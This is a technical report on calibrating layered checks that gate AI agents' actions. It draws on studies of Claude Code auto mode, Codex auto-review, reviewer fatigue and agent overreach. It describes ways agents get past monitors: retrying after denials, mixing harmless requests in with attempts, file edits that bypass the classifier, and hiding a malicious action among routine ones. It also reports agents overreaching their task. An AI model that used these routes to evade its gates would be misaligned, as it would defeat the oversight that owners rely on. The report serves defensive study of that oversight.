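The most useful evidence would be every check's score on every action in a large labelled set, evaluated at the thresholds the gate will use. About 20 joint misses are needed to estimate the joint miss rate to within roughly half its value. At a rate of 1.4%, observing that many takes about 1,400 dangerous actions. For all five of Yang's checks, which missed together twice in 560, it would take about 5,600. The actions should include real overreaches by agents, and a separate set should come from people who have seen the checks and are trying to get past them.

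The checks also need to be more varied. Yang compared search patterns with general chat models and had no usable result for anything in between, such as a permission system or a small classifier trained for the task. Each record should include the exact model version and the reviewer's decision on any action referred for review.

False holds are much easier to study than false passes, because most ordinary traffic is acceptable. Measuring a false-hold rate of 10% to within one percentage point would take about 3,500 labelled acceptable actions. Researchers can start without collecting new data, because Yang has published the five checks' verdicts on all 1,119 actions, including the 379 acceptable ones.

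An owner with few labels can still look for errors that judges share. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, only one of which can be true. If two models accept both, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. For the refund agent, the owner could ask two judges whether a refund goes to the customer who paid, and separately whether it goes to someone else. The method gives only a lower bound on shared errors, because it misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one.

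## What happens to held actions

A false hold might waste one of the agent's steps, make a customer wait a day, or end the task, depending on what happens next. How holds are handled also affects how many unacceptable actions eventually run. If reviewers approve every held action, the gate prevents no unacceptable actions, even if it catches nearly all of them.

### Refusal, retry and referral

After a *refusal*, the action does not run and nobody reconsiders it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Claude Code setting for unattended scripts that denies almost anything that would normally prompt the user. A false hold in that setting can make the whole task fail if the task needed the action.

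A *retry* sends the agent back with a reason. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents this for Codex, a programming agent that works inside a sandbox (an environment with restricted access to files and the network). When the agent asks to act outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer model decides whether to allow it. After a denial, the agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user, and must not use a workaround to reach the same result. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

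A *referral* leaves the decision to a person, who may approve the action after all.

Retries reduce the harm from false holds, but they also give an agent more chances to get an unacceptable action through. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time. An identical request will probably get an identical verdict, so the real figure should be lower unless the agent changes its approach. To limit attempts, Claude Code returns to manual approval after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. In Codex, any approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so only the 10-in-50 limit stops an agent that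 mixes harmless requests in with its attempts.

### Small rates over a long session

If a gate has a false-hold rate of $H$ and errs independently on $n$ acceptable actions, the chance of at least one false hold is

$$1-(1-H)^n .$$

At auto mode's false-hold rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one false hold, and a session of 1,000 has a 98% chance. To keep 95% of 200-action sessions free of false holds, the rate would have to fall to 0.026%. This is the Šidák calculation again, with actions in place of checks.

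If a session's length is counted in actions, the rate of mistaken denials must also be per action. OpenAI's reviewer denied about 1% of the requests it saw but only 0.07% of all actions, because most actions never reached it. Even if every denial were a mistake, a session of 200 typical actions would have a 13% chance of at least one mistaken denial.

In practice, errors probably cluster, because a classifier that misunderstands one step of a task may misunderstand the next. Clustering leaves the average at 0.8 false holds per 200 actions but concentrates them in fewer sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a denial. Independent errors on 0.4% of actions would produce that share if sessions averaged about 26 actions. Longer sessions would suggest that errors cluster or are less frequent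 than 0.4%, especially since some of the denials were presumably correct.

Clustering also affects how to interpret auto mode's fallback to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row. At a false-hold rate of 0.4%, three independent false holds would occur in about one of every 16 million sets of three actions. It is more likely that the agent is persisting with something unacceptable or that the classifier has misread the whole task.

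### Why most holds can be false

Let $b$ be the share of proposed actions that are unacceptable, and $M$ the gate's false-pass rate. The share of holds that are false is

$$\frac{(1-b)H}{(1-b)H+b(1-M)} .$$

Auto mode's measured rates are 0.4% for false holds and 17% for false passes. If one action in a thousand is unacceptable, then out of 10,000 actions the gate holds about 8 of the 10 unacceptable ones and 40 of the 9,990 acceptable ones. It handles 99.6% of actions correctly, but 83% of its holds are false. If one action in a hundred were unacceptable, 32% of holds would be false. Correct and false holds are equally common when about one action in 200 is unacceptable.

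Harmful actions may well be rarer than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify about a million tool calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Many of those were ordinary acts such as emailing a customer, so only a fraction of the 0.8% can have been unacceptable. Reversible actions can be unacceptable too, so this figure is a rough guide rather than an estimate of $b$.

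A person who reviews the holds will therefore mostly see actions that should have run. The proportion is even higher when no gate filters the prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were bad. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may reject a plan because they don't want it, even if it isn't dangerous. Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires showing them actions known to be dangerous.

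### The study of 1,053 testers

For an Anthropic study published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's decision. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

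Testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same set (89.0%), including 137 that testers also stopped. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

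If every command needed approval from both auto mode and a tester, only the 110 that neither stopped would run. That would lower the miss rate from auto mode's 11.0% to 10.4%, but a person would have to review every command. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked but only 5% (95% interval roughly 2% to 11%) of the ones it missed, where a second check was most needed. The correlation between the two sets of misses was only 0.09, so the gain is small mainly because the testers stopped so few commands, not because their misses were correlated with auto mode's.

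The testers also got worse at stopping dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, though the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been clicking fastest from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting. The testers were not protecting their own code and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. The commands were also chosen to be clearly dangerous. The result is good evidence that people often approve such commands without reading them, but weaker evidence of how an engineer guarding a production database would behave. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

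Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and one of the Gusto engineers Vorwerck interviewed turns off auto mode when working on production systems and checks each call by hand. If others do the same, the manual sessions contained riskier work, and some of the difference would remain even if both kinds of review were equally good.

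### The false-pass rate after review

Suppose a gate refers every hold to a person. Let $r$ be the share of the referred unacceptable actions that people approve. An unacceptable action then runs either because the gate passes it, with probability $M$, or because the gate holds it and a person approves it, with probability $(1-M)r$. The false-pass rate after review is

$$F=M+(1-M)r=1-(1-M)(1-r).$$

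The second form shows that an unacceptable action is now stopped only if the gate holds it and the person refuses it. Yang's two ways of counting a referral correspond to $r=0$ and $r=1$.

In the tester study, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, so $r=85\%$. If auto mode had referred these commands to the testers instead of refusing them, and the testers had made the same decisions, 87% of the dangerous commands would have run instead of 11%. That is slightly more than the 86.4% that the testers approved on their own, because the six commands that only the testers stopped would never have reached them. A prompt that explained the classifier's objection would probably lead to more refusals, but the study did not test one.

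Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured $r$ for everyday tasks. The 113 participants had no professional software background, and each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's task required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 actions and referred 10 to the participant. A third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

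The model referred all seven overreach actions, so $M$ was zero, but the participants approved 46.1% of them. A gate that never missed therefore had a false-pass rate of 46.1% after review. In the third group, only some holds went to a person. If a gate refers a share $q$ of its holds and refuses the rest, the formula becomes

$$F=M+(1-M)qr .$$

Of 245 overreach actions, the participants' "allow" rules let 15 run automatically, their "never" rules blocked 31, and their "ask" rules sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133. This gives $M=6.1\%$, $q=86.5\%$ and $r=66.8\%$, so $F$ is 60.4%. When $r$ is high, an "ask" rule gives much less protection than a "never" rule, even though choosing "ask" may feel cautious. Claude Code has hard denials that work like "never" rules, covering actions such as sending secrets outside the organisation, and a user cannot approve these actions from within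 auto mode.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted any action the task did not require as overreach, but a participant may have welcomed the extra help. Participants approved a call to confirm the flight 84% to 100% of the time, depending on the group, but a public post about the trip only 21% to 48% of the time. When prompted, they also approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. Those approvals are harder to attribute to a difference of opinion between Yan and the participants.

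Review repaired most false holds. The model referred 3 of the 11 required actions (27%), but participants in that group lost only 3.1% of required actions.

### How false holds can raise the approval rate

More false holds mean more prompts, and a larger share of them will be for harmless actions. Both changes can teach a reviewer to approve without looking. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, so a system should not treat them as a preference. The wording of the prompts also affects $r$. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier findings that people accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate, and adds that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it.

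People can also switch the gate off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or exposed files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. If a quarter of unacceptable actions arise in sessions with no gate, and the gate misses 17% of the rest, the overall false-pass rate is 38%.

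People may still supervise an agent whose actions are approved automatically. In Anthropic's usage data, full auto-approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, but the share of turns users interrupted also rose, from 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to watch the agent and step in instead of approving actions in advance. That works for a bad edit to a file, but not for a refund that has already gone out.

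*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how reviewer fatigue could make a stricter gate less safe. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first $C$ referrals. Each referral after that raises the chance of approving a dangerous action by two percentage points, up to 80%. With $C=25$ and a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the gate referred everything. The best setting referred 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a gate that referred 88% of routine actions, and never against one that referred 26%.

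Turan stresses that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The tester study supports the direction of the curve but not its starting point, since even fresh testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands. Yan's experiment does not support a fatigue effect over short sessions. Cutting the number of required actions referred from 11 to 3 did not lower $r$, which was 40.3% with all 18 prompts and 46.1% with 10. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to set in.

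Reviewer fatigue can cancel the benefit of stricter thresholds, and the amount needed can be calculated for a given gate. The refund gate holds 92.1% of single-fault refunds at its stricter thresholds and 81.5% at its looser ones. Since $1-F=(1-M)(1-r)$, the stricter thresholds stop more bad refunds after review only if reviewers' refusal rate with a queue of 1,500 cases is at least 88% of their rate with a queue of about 570. Reviewers who refuse 90% of bad refunds in the shorter queue would have to refuse at least 80% in the longer one. If the refusal rate instead fell from 17% to 5%, as it did among the testers, the stricter thresholds would stop 4.6% of bad refunds and the looser ones 13.9%.

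### Auto mode's second look

A model can also review held actions, as the second stage of auto mode does. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so its false-hold rate can't be higher than that of either stage alone, and its false-pass rate can't be lower.

The referral formula also applies when the second stage, rather than a person, reviews held actions. Here $r$ is the share of correctly held actions that the second stage lets through. For the 52 real overreaches, the second stage raised misses from 6.6% to 17%, so $0.17=0.066+0.934\,r$ and $r=11\%$. For the synthetic attempts to leak data, $r$ is 4%. On ordinary traffic, the second stage cleared 95% of the first stage's mistaken flags, cutting false holds from 8.5% to 0.4%. It is a useful reviewer because it clears most mistaken flags but few correct ones, whereas the testers approved 85% of the commands that auto mode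 was right to block.

With so few real overreaches, both miss rates are imprecise. The 17% is about 9 cases. The 6.6% is between 3 and 4 cases, perhaps because Anthropic averaged several runs, and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 18%. That overlaps the interval around the 17%, but the two rates describe the same actions, and the second stage can only add misses. It added five or six, which puts $r$ between about 5% and 24%.

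The 52 cases are also limited to overreaches that a person denied at the time or flagged afterwards. Auto mode may do better or worse on overreaches that nobody noticed. The figures don't cover every route to harm either, since Ji and colleagues found that file edits could bypass the classifier altogether.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

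Whether the second look is worthwhile depends on how rare unacceptable actions are and how much harm a false hold does. If one action in a thousand is unacceptable, the second look prevents about 810 false holds per 10,000 actions and adds about one false pass. It is then worthwhile if one false pass does less harm than about 780 false holds, which may not be a hard condition to meet for a coding agent that can retry. A session of 200 actions would average 17 false holds with the first stage alone and 0.8 with both. If each of those 17 became a prompt, three sessions would take a user past the 50 prompts at which the testers were catching about 5%.

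A conjunctive version would block an action if either stage flagged it. Its false-pass rate would be at most 6.6% and its false-hold rate at least 8.5%. Anthropic's results can't show how far below 6.6% the false-pass rate would be, because the second stage never evaluates actions that the first stage clears.

### Evidence on stricter gates with review

No published study has varied a gate's thresholds and followed the held actions through to people's final decisions. An experiment could randomly assign reviewers to a strict or a lenient gate, plant the same unacceptable actions in both streams of work, and count how many eventually run. It should also count the acceptable actions that people refuse or that the agent abandons, because the two error rates after review are the ones that matter to the owner.

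A stricter gate changes both the number of prompts and the share of them that are harmless, so an experiment would need to vary these in separate groups to tell which one raises $r$. If the number matters most, an owner could spread the work over more reviewers. That would not help if the share matters most, because each reviewer would still see mostly harmless actions. The experiment should also vary whether the prompts state why the gate held the action.

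Such a study must be larger and longer than the existing ones. Distinguishing a 40% approval rate from a 50% rate takes roughly 390 people per group if each sees one planted action. Planting several actions per person would reduce that number, but too many would make people unusually alert. The sessions should run well past 50 prompts, on work that the reviewers care about. A company that already refers actions to its own staff could do this at little cost by planting harmless imitations of bad refunds in the normal queue and recording where each one fell in the reviewer's day.

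## Choosing the thresholds together

A false hold costs the owner about the same whichever check raises the alarm, but the failures that the checks prevent can differ greatly in frequency and harm. A good design therefore accepts more false alarms from the checks that prevent the most harm. An owner can work through it in six steps:

1. List every way an action can be unacceptable, including failures that no check covers yet.
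2. Group the checks under the requirement they test, and decide whether to combine the scores within each group or keep separate vetoes.
3. For each kind of failure, estimate its frequency and cost, and set the highest false-pass rate that would be tolerable.
4. Put a price on a false hold.
5. Choose the thresholds that minimise the expected cost, then tighten any that break a limit from step 3.
6. Run the complete gate on fresh labelled actions.

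A false hold takes up the reviewer's time, makes the customer wait, risks the task failing and leads to retries. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that stopping at the first failed check saves money on checking, but not on the extra model calls that false rejections cause. A false pass can do harm beyond the action itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models errors that spread through later unreviewed actions, so each unreviewed action does more harm as the agent's autonomy grows.

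### The cost rule for separate requirements

Let $q$ be the share of proposed actions that are acceptable and $c$ the loss from a false hold. A share $p_i$ of proposed actions have failure $i$, and each one that the gate passes causes a loss $C_i$. Let $f_{0,i}$ be the density of score $i$ among acceptable actions and $f_{1,i}$ its density among actions with failure $i$.

Suppose the owner raises threshold $t_i$ by a tiny amount $\delta$. The gate then holds about $q f_{0,i}(t_i)\,\delta$ more acceptable actions, at a cost of $c$ each, and catches about $p_i f_{1,i}(t_i)\,\delta$ more bad ones, saving $C_i$ each. Raising the threshold pays until the two amounts are equal:

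$$\frac{f_{1,i}(t_i)}{f_{0,i}(t_i)}=\frac{q\,c}{p_i\,C_i}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio of failing to acceptable actions at the threshold. The rule assumes that this ratio falls as the score rises, and that error rates are small enough that two checks seldom flag the same acceptable action. Equal thresholds are best only if the checks are equally good and $p_iC_i$ is the same for every failure, which would be a coincidence.

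In the refund model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at score $s$ is $-3s-4.5$, so

$$t_i=-\frac{4.5+\ln\!\big(qc/(p_iC_i)\big)}{3}.$$

Suppose 99% of proposed refunds are acceptable, a false hold costs 1, and each bad refund has one fault. A refund to the wrong customer is the rarest fault but costs 2,000, because the money is seldom recovered.

| Failure | Frequency | Cost | Required likelihood ratio | Threshold | Miss rate | Alarm rate |
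|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not authorised | 0.6% | 100 | 1.65 | −1.67 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| Over the limit | 0.3% | 100 | 3.30 | −1.90 | 13.5% | 2.9% |
| Wrong customer | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.495 | −1.27 | 4.1% | 10.3% |

If the checks err independently, the gate holds 17.0% of acceptable refunds. The next table compares these thresholds with the earlier ones over 10,000 proposed refunds, expressing the total loss from errors as an equivalent number of false holds. The loss would be 29,000 with no gate and 9,900 if every refund were held.

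| Thresholds | Good refunds held | Cost of bad refunds passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All −2.128 (5% false-hold budget) | 487 | 5,373 | 5,860 |
| All −1.645 (5% alarm rate per check) | 1,412 | 2,296 | 3,708 |
| All −1.355 (5% miss rate per check) | 2,383 | 1,207 | 3,590 |
| All −1.46 (best common threshold) | 1,992 | 1,542 | 3,534 |
| −1.67, −1.90 and −1.27 | 1,686 | 1,590 | 3,276 |

The unequal thresholds cost 7% less than the best common threshold. They pass slightly more bad refunds on average than thresholds of −1.645 do (8.6 versus 7.9), but only about half as many expensive ones.

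The cost rule is approximate because it ignores overlapping alarms and bad refunds that a check happens to stop through a false alarm. Under independence, the exact optimal thresholds are −1.62, −1.85 and −1.23, but they lower the total cost by only about 0.2%. Small errors in the assumed costs also do little harm. If the wrong-customer cost were 4,000, that threshold would move by 0.23, lowering its miss rate from 4.1% to 2.5% and raising its alarm rate from 10.3% to 15.0%.

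When a gate's scores take only a few values, there are few meaningfully different thresholds to choose from. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that scores an agent's plan by its lowest-scoring step and admits the plan if that score is at least 0.80. The 979 admitted plans had only four different scores. Raising the threshold to 0.81 would still admit all of them, and raising it slightly further would reject 105.

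A language model that decides for itself when to hold can choose a poor threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent with accurate probabilities should act only if its chance of being right is at least $1-c/C$, where $c$ is the harm of asking a person and $C$ is the harm of an error. That threshold is 99% when an error is 100 times as bad as asking. They told eight models how reliable each prediction was and recorded when the models asked. GPT-5-mini switched from asking to acting at about 53% accuracy and GPT-5-nano at 91%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as asking raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%, or to 79% when it could also reason at length. It seems safer to ask a judge for a score and set the threshold outside the model.

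### The bounds without independence

With no assumption about dependence, the false-hold rate at the new thresholds is between 10.3% and 17.9%. The 17.0% figure, which assumes independence, is again near the top of that range.

The cost rule has a further justification here. By the upper bounds on both error rates, the expected cost per proposed action is at most

$$q\,c\sum_i h_i+\sum_i p_i\,C_i\,m_i .$$

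The rule's thresholds minimise this limit. In the example, the limit is 3,559 per 10,000 refunds, 9% above the cost under independence. The rule is therefore a cautious choice for an owner who knows nothing about the correlations.

An owner who has measured the correlations can choose better thresholds. If the checks raise false alarms on the same odd-looking refunds, tightening the two looser checks adds few new false holds. In the extreme case, where an acceptable refund always gets the same score on all three checks, only the strictest threshold affects the false-hold rate. The owner should then raise the other two to match it, and the best common threshold is about −1.14.

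### A cap instead of a price

The owner may not want to put a price on sending money to the wrong customer, and may instead require the customer check to miss at most 1% of such refunds. The check's threshold then rises from −1.27 to −0.67, and its alarm rate rises from 10.3% to 25.0%. The other two thresholds stay the same because their costs haven't changed. The gate then holds 30.7% of acceptable refunds if the checks are independent, and between 25.0% and 32.7% without that assumption.

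Per 10,000 refunds, the cap adds about 1,350 false holds and stops about 0.3 more misdirected refunds, or about one for every 4,600 extra holds. The last step towards the cap adds the most false holds per misdirected refund stopped. Under the cost rule, a threshold of −0.67 would be right only if a misdirected refund cost about 11,800. A 5% cap would change nothing, because the threshold set by the cost rule already meets it.

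Every fixed error rate implies a judgment in this way about how bad each error is. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, objected on these grounds to the tests Berger and Hsu had proposed for deciding whether two drugs act alike. A regulator has to accept or reject a drug, so Lindley wanted it to state how bad each error would be and choose the decision with the lower expected loss. A fixed 5% level also implies a loss function, but one that nobody has stated or examined. In the simplest case, the implied loss jumps from its lowest to its highest value as soon as the difference between the drugs crosses the permitted limit.

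Choosing the thresholds together can change the decision substantially. Lindley considered a drug whose permitted difference was between −1 and 1, with an estimate that had a standard deviation of 0.2. The usual pair of 5% tests accepts the drug if the estimated difference is within 0.66 of zero. A smooth loss function with the same 19-to-1 ratio between the worst errors of each kind accepts it if the estimate is within 0.98 of zero. Lindley suspected that this function responded too weakly to uncertainty and preferred something in between, but thought drug companies and regulators should choose.

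For the refund gate, a 5% miss rate on every check is right only if an unauthorised refund is about 255 times as bad as a false hold, a refund over the limit 510 times as bad, and a misdirected refund 1,530 times as bad. These ratios rise only because the failures get rarer. Dividing a 5% false-hold budget equally among the checks implies ratios of 25, 50 and 150. An owner who finds these numbers absurd has good reason to reject equal error rates.

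Caps still have one advantage over price-based thresholds, which depend on how often each failure occurs. An attacker or a new version of the agent can suddenly change that frequency, but a cap on the miss rate doesn't depend on it. It seems reasonable to use prices for ordinary failures and keep caps for the few that the business could not absorb, after working out what each cap implies.

### Why repeated checks depend on each other

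With separate requirements, the cost rule sets each threshold without looking at the others. This no longer works when two checks look for the same fault, because catching a bad action is worth something only if the other check would have missed it. If both look for a failure with frequency $p$ and cost $C$, and they err independently, the best threshold for the first satisfies

$$\frac{f_{1}(t_1)}{f_{0}(t_1)}=\frac{q\,c\,(1-h_2)}{p\,C\,m_2}.$$

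When the second check has a lower miss rate $m_2$, the first check should require a more suspicious score before holding an action. For unauthorised refunds, if the second check misses 30%, the first should use a threshold of −2.07, at which it misses 18%. If the second misses only 10%, the first can use a looser threshold of −2.42, at which it misses 28%.

The theory behind this result is *decentralised detection*, which Tenney and Sandell started in *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (1981). It concerns sensors that each send a short message, such as yes or no, to a centre that makes the final decision. If the sensors' readings are independent given the truth, each sensor should compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold that depends on the other sensors' rules. Tsitsiklis notes in *Decentralized Detection* that this still applies when the centre's rule is fixed in advance, as it is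 in a conjunctive gate.

A designer can find the thresholds by adjusting one check at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeating until nothing changes. No step can raise the cost, but the process may stop at a combination that can be improved only by changing several thresholds at once, so it is worth trying several starting points. For two equally good authorisation checks, this method gives thresholds of about −2.19. Each check then misses 21% of unacceptable refunds, but together they miss 4.3% and hold 2.9% of acceptable ones. The best single check misses 9.1% and holds 4.8%.

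Even identical sensors sometimes work better with different thresholds. In an example from Tenney and Sandell that Tsitsiklis describes, the penalty is 1 if one sensor is wrong and far more than 2 if both are. The two sensors should then use different thresholds, to make it unlikely that both are wrong at once. Tsitsiklis calls this penalty somewhat artificial and reports that when identical sensors only have to minimise the probability of a wrong final decision, equal thresholds usually do nearly as well as the best thresholds.

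Correlated errors make the problem much harder. Tsitsiklis shows that a single threshold per sensor may no longer be best and that the general problem is NP-complete even for two sensors, so no fast method is likely to solve every case. Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors*, still find no general, computationally feasible solution for dependent readings. A gate's designer has an easier task because the all-must-pass rule is fixed and each check has one threshold. With two or three checks, a computer can try every combination on a grid against the labelled actions, which automatically accounts for the measured overlap.

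Ignoring the overlap between two checks can let through more bad refunds. Suppose the two authorisation scores have a correlation of 0.72 among both good and bad refunds. The best common threshold is then about −1.95, and the pair misses 7.8% of bad refunds and holds 4.2% of acceptable ones. If the designer keeps the thresholds of −2.19 that are best for independent checks, the pair misses 12.2% of bad refunds, more than the best single check did.

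It may be better to ignore a weaker check than to set a threshold for it. Willett, Swaszek and Blum (2000), in *The good, bad, and ugly*, studied two sensors with correlated normal noise and found that it is sometimes best to ignore one of them or give it two thresholds. Neither is best when the noise is independent. Yagnik (2019), in *Decentralized Detection With Correlated Gaussian Observations*, finds that one threshold per sensor is enough for an all-must-agree rule if the signal at each sensor is at least $\rho$ times as strong as at the other, where $\rho$ is the correlation.

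The earlier pair of checks with a correlation of 0.72, whose average scores differ between good and bad refunds by 3 and 1 standard deviations, fails this condition because 1 is less than $0.72\times3$. If the stronger check has a threshold of −1.67, the likelihood ratio among refunds that clear it is at most 0.14 at every score on the weaker check. A hold requires a ratio of at least 1.65, so the owner should drop the weaker check.

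Yagnik's calculations show that the kind of correlation matters. The sensor readings are correlated when the signal is present and independent when it is absent. This corresponds to checks whose scores are correlated only on acceptable actions, which helps a conjunctive gate. With signal strengths of 1.5 and 2, the error rate was 15.2% for the better sensor alone, 13.4% for both sensors at a correlation of 0.3, and 11.6% for both at 0.9. With strengths of 1 and 3, the best rule Yagnik found used only the stronger sensor at a correlation of 0.3 but used both at 0.9. Yagnik's search method can miss the best solution, so small differences deserve some caution.

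### When to change the gate instead

Better scores can help far more than better thresholds. If the average scores of good and bad refunds were 3.5 standard deviations apart instead of 3, the total under the cost rule would fall from 3,276 to about 2,040, a 38% saving compared with 7% from making the thresholds unequal.

Sometimes the missing information is what the user permits. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 143 actions by three coding agents that went beyond what a benchmark's rules allowed. In 132 of them, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Adding a sentence that stated the permitted scope cut the checkers' miss rates on the same actions from 67–92% to 8–26%. False holds also fell, from 10–42% to 2–3%, so the added sentence reduced both errors,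 which moving a threshold can't do. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, and real users would probably write less complete ones.

More information about the action's target did not help until the checker was given the rule. For cancelled computing jobs, a common checking procedure missed 55% of the bad actions with the original requests and 60% after the scope was stated, because the command often contained only a job number. It missed 4% once the checker also had access to earlier tool outputs, which identified the job's owner.

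A more capable kind of check can also be worth the extra resources it uses. On attacks that depend mainly on intent, *AgentTrust* (2026) measured 48% accuracy for text rules and 84% to 85% for four language-model judges. Changing the threshold could not have closed that gap, because the rules did not detect the relevant difference.

A second look is worthwhile if it releases many false holds and very few correct ones. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the second stage released 95% of the first stage's mistaken flags, about 11% of its correct flags on real overreaches, and 4% of those on synthetic data leaks. Suppose the refund gate had a similar second stage that cost nothing to run and released bad refunds at the same rate whatever their fault. The owner should then make the first stage much stricter, because most of its false holds would do no harm. Even so, if the second stage released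 11% of the bad refunds flagged, the total cost would rise from 3,276 to about 3,590. At 4%, it would fall to about 1,560, although the first stage would have to flag 62% of good refunds. When failures are expensive, the share of bad actions that the second look releases matters much more than the number of false holds it clears.

The same reasoning applies if people review the holds. If reviewers approve a share $r$ of the bad actions referred to them, a hold saves only $(1-r)C_i$, and the cost rule should use that amount.

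Removing a check is best when its false alarms cost more than the failures it prevents. A yes-or-no check on a separate requirement earns its place only if

$$p_i\,C_i\,(1-m_i)\ >\ q\,c\,h_i .$$

Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 refunds and costs 100. A check that catches 90% of these faults is worth having only if it holds less than 0.9% of acceptable refunds. For a repeated check, the owner should replace $1-m_i$ with the share of bad actions that only this check catches. The cloud rules that Yang added to a set of text patterns caught nothing that three judges had missed, so on that evidence any false alarm would be a reason to leave them out.

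### Testing the result and recalibrating

Suppose the owner will tolerate false-pass rates of 20% for unauthorised refunds, 20% for those over the limit and 10% for misdirected ones. The priced thresholds give rates of 8.0%, 11.6% and 3.8%, assuming independence. To have an 80% chance of showing at 90% confidence that each rate is below its limit, the owner needs roughly 40, 90 and 80 fresh bad refunds of the three kinds, respectively. If the limit for misdirected refunds were 5%, that test alone would need about 1,400. Verifying a limit just above the gate's true error rate takes a very large number of test cases, so the owner should leave some margin when choosing it.

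The test has to cover the whole gate, because later steps can approve an action that one threshold would have stopped. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one of the runs by Yang and colleagues, in which the permitted scope was stated, it gave 76 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. A test of the authorisation rating alone would have counted those 16 as caught.

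If costs or failure frequencies change, the owner can recompute the thresholds from the existing scores. The limits on false passes remain valid for each kind of failure if every threshold stays the same or rises, but lowering any threshold requires a new test.

A new model, prompt or source of information in any check changes the scores, so the owner needs new labelled results for both good and bad actions. The owner also needs new results when a change in the agent, its tools or its users brings in new kinds of action. If a change affects one of several repeated checks, the others need new thresholds too.

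Replacing a model can look like an improvement if the owner measures only one type of error. Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code's checker and kept the old thresholds. False passes fell from 10 to 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions, but false holds rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorised ones. The new model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

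The owner may not know that a model has changed. In Yang's five-check study, an older version of Opus answered 50 batches, and in 36 of them the only sign of the change was the version name recorded with each call. A gate should log that name for every decision and alert the owner when it changes.
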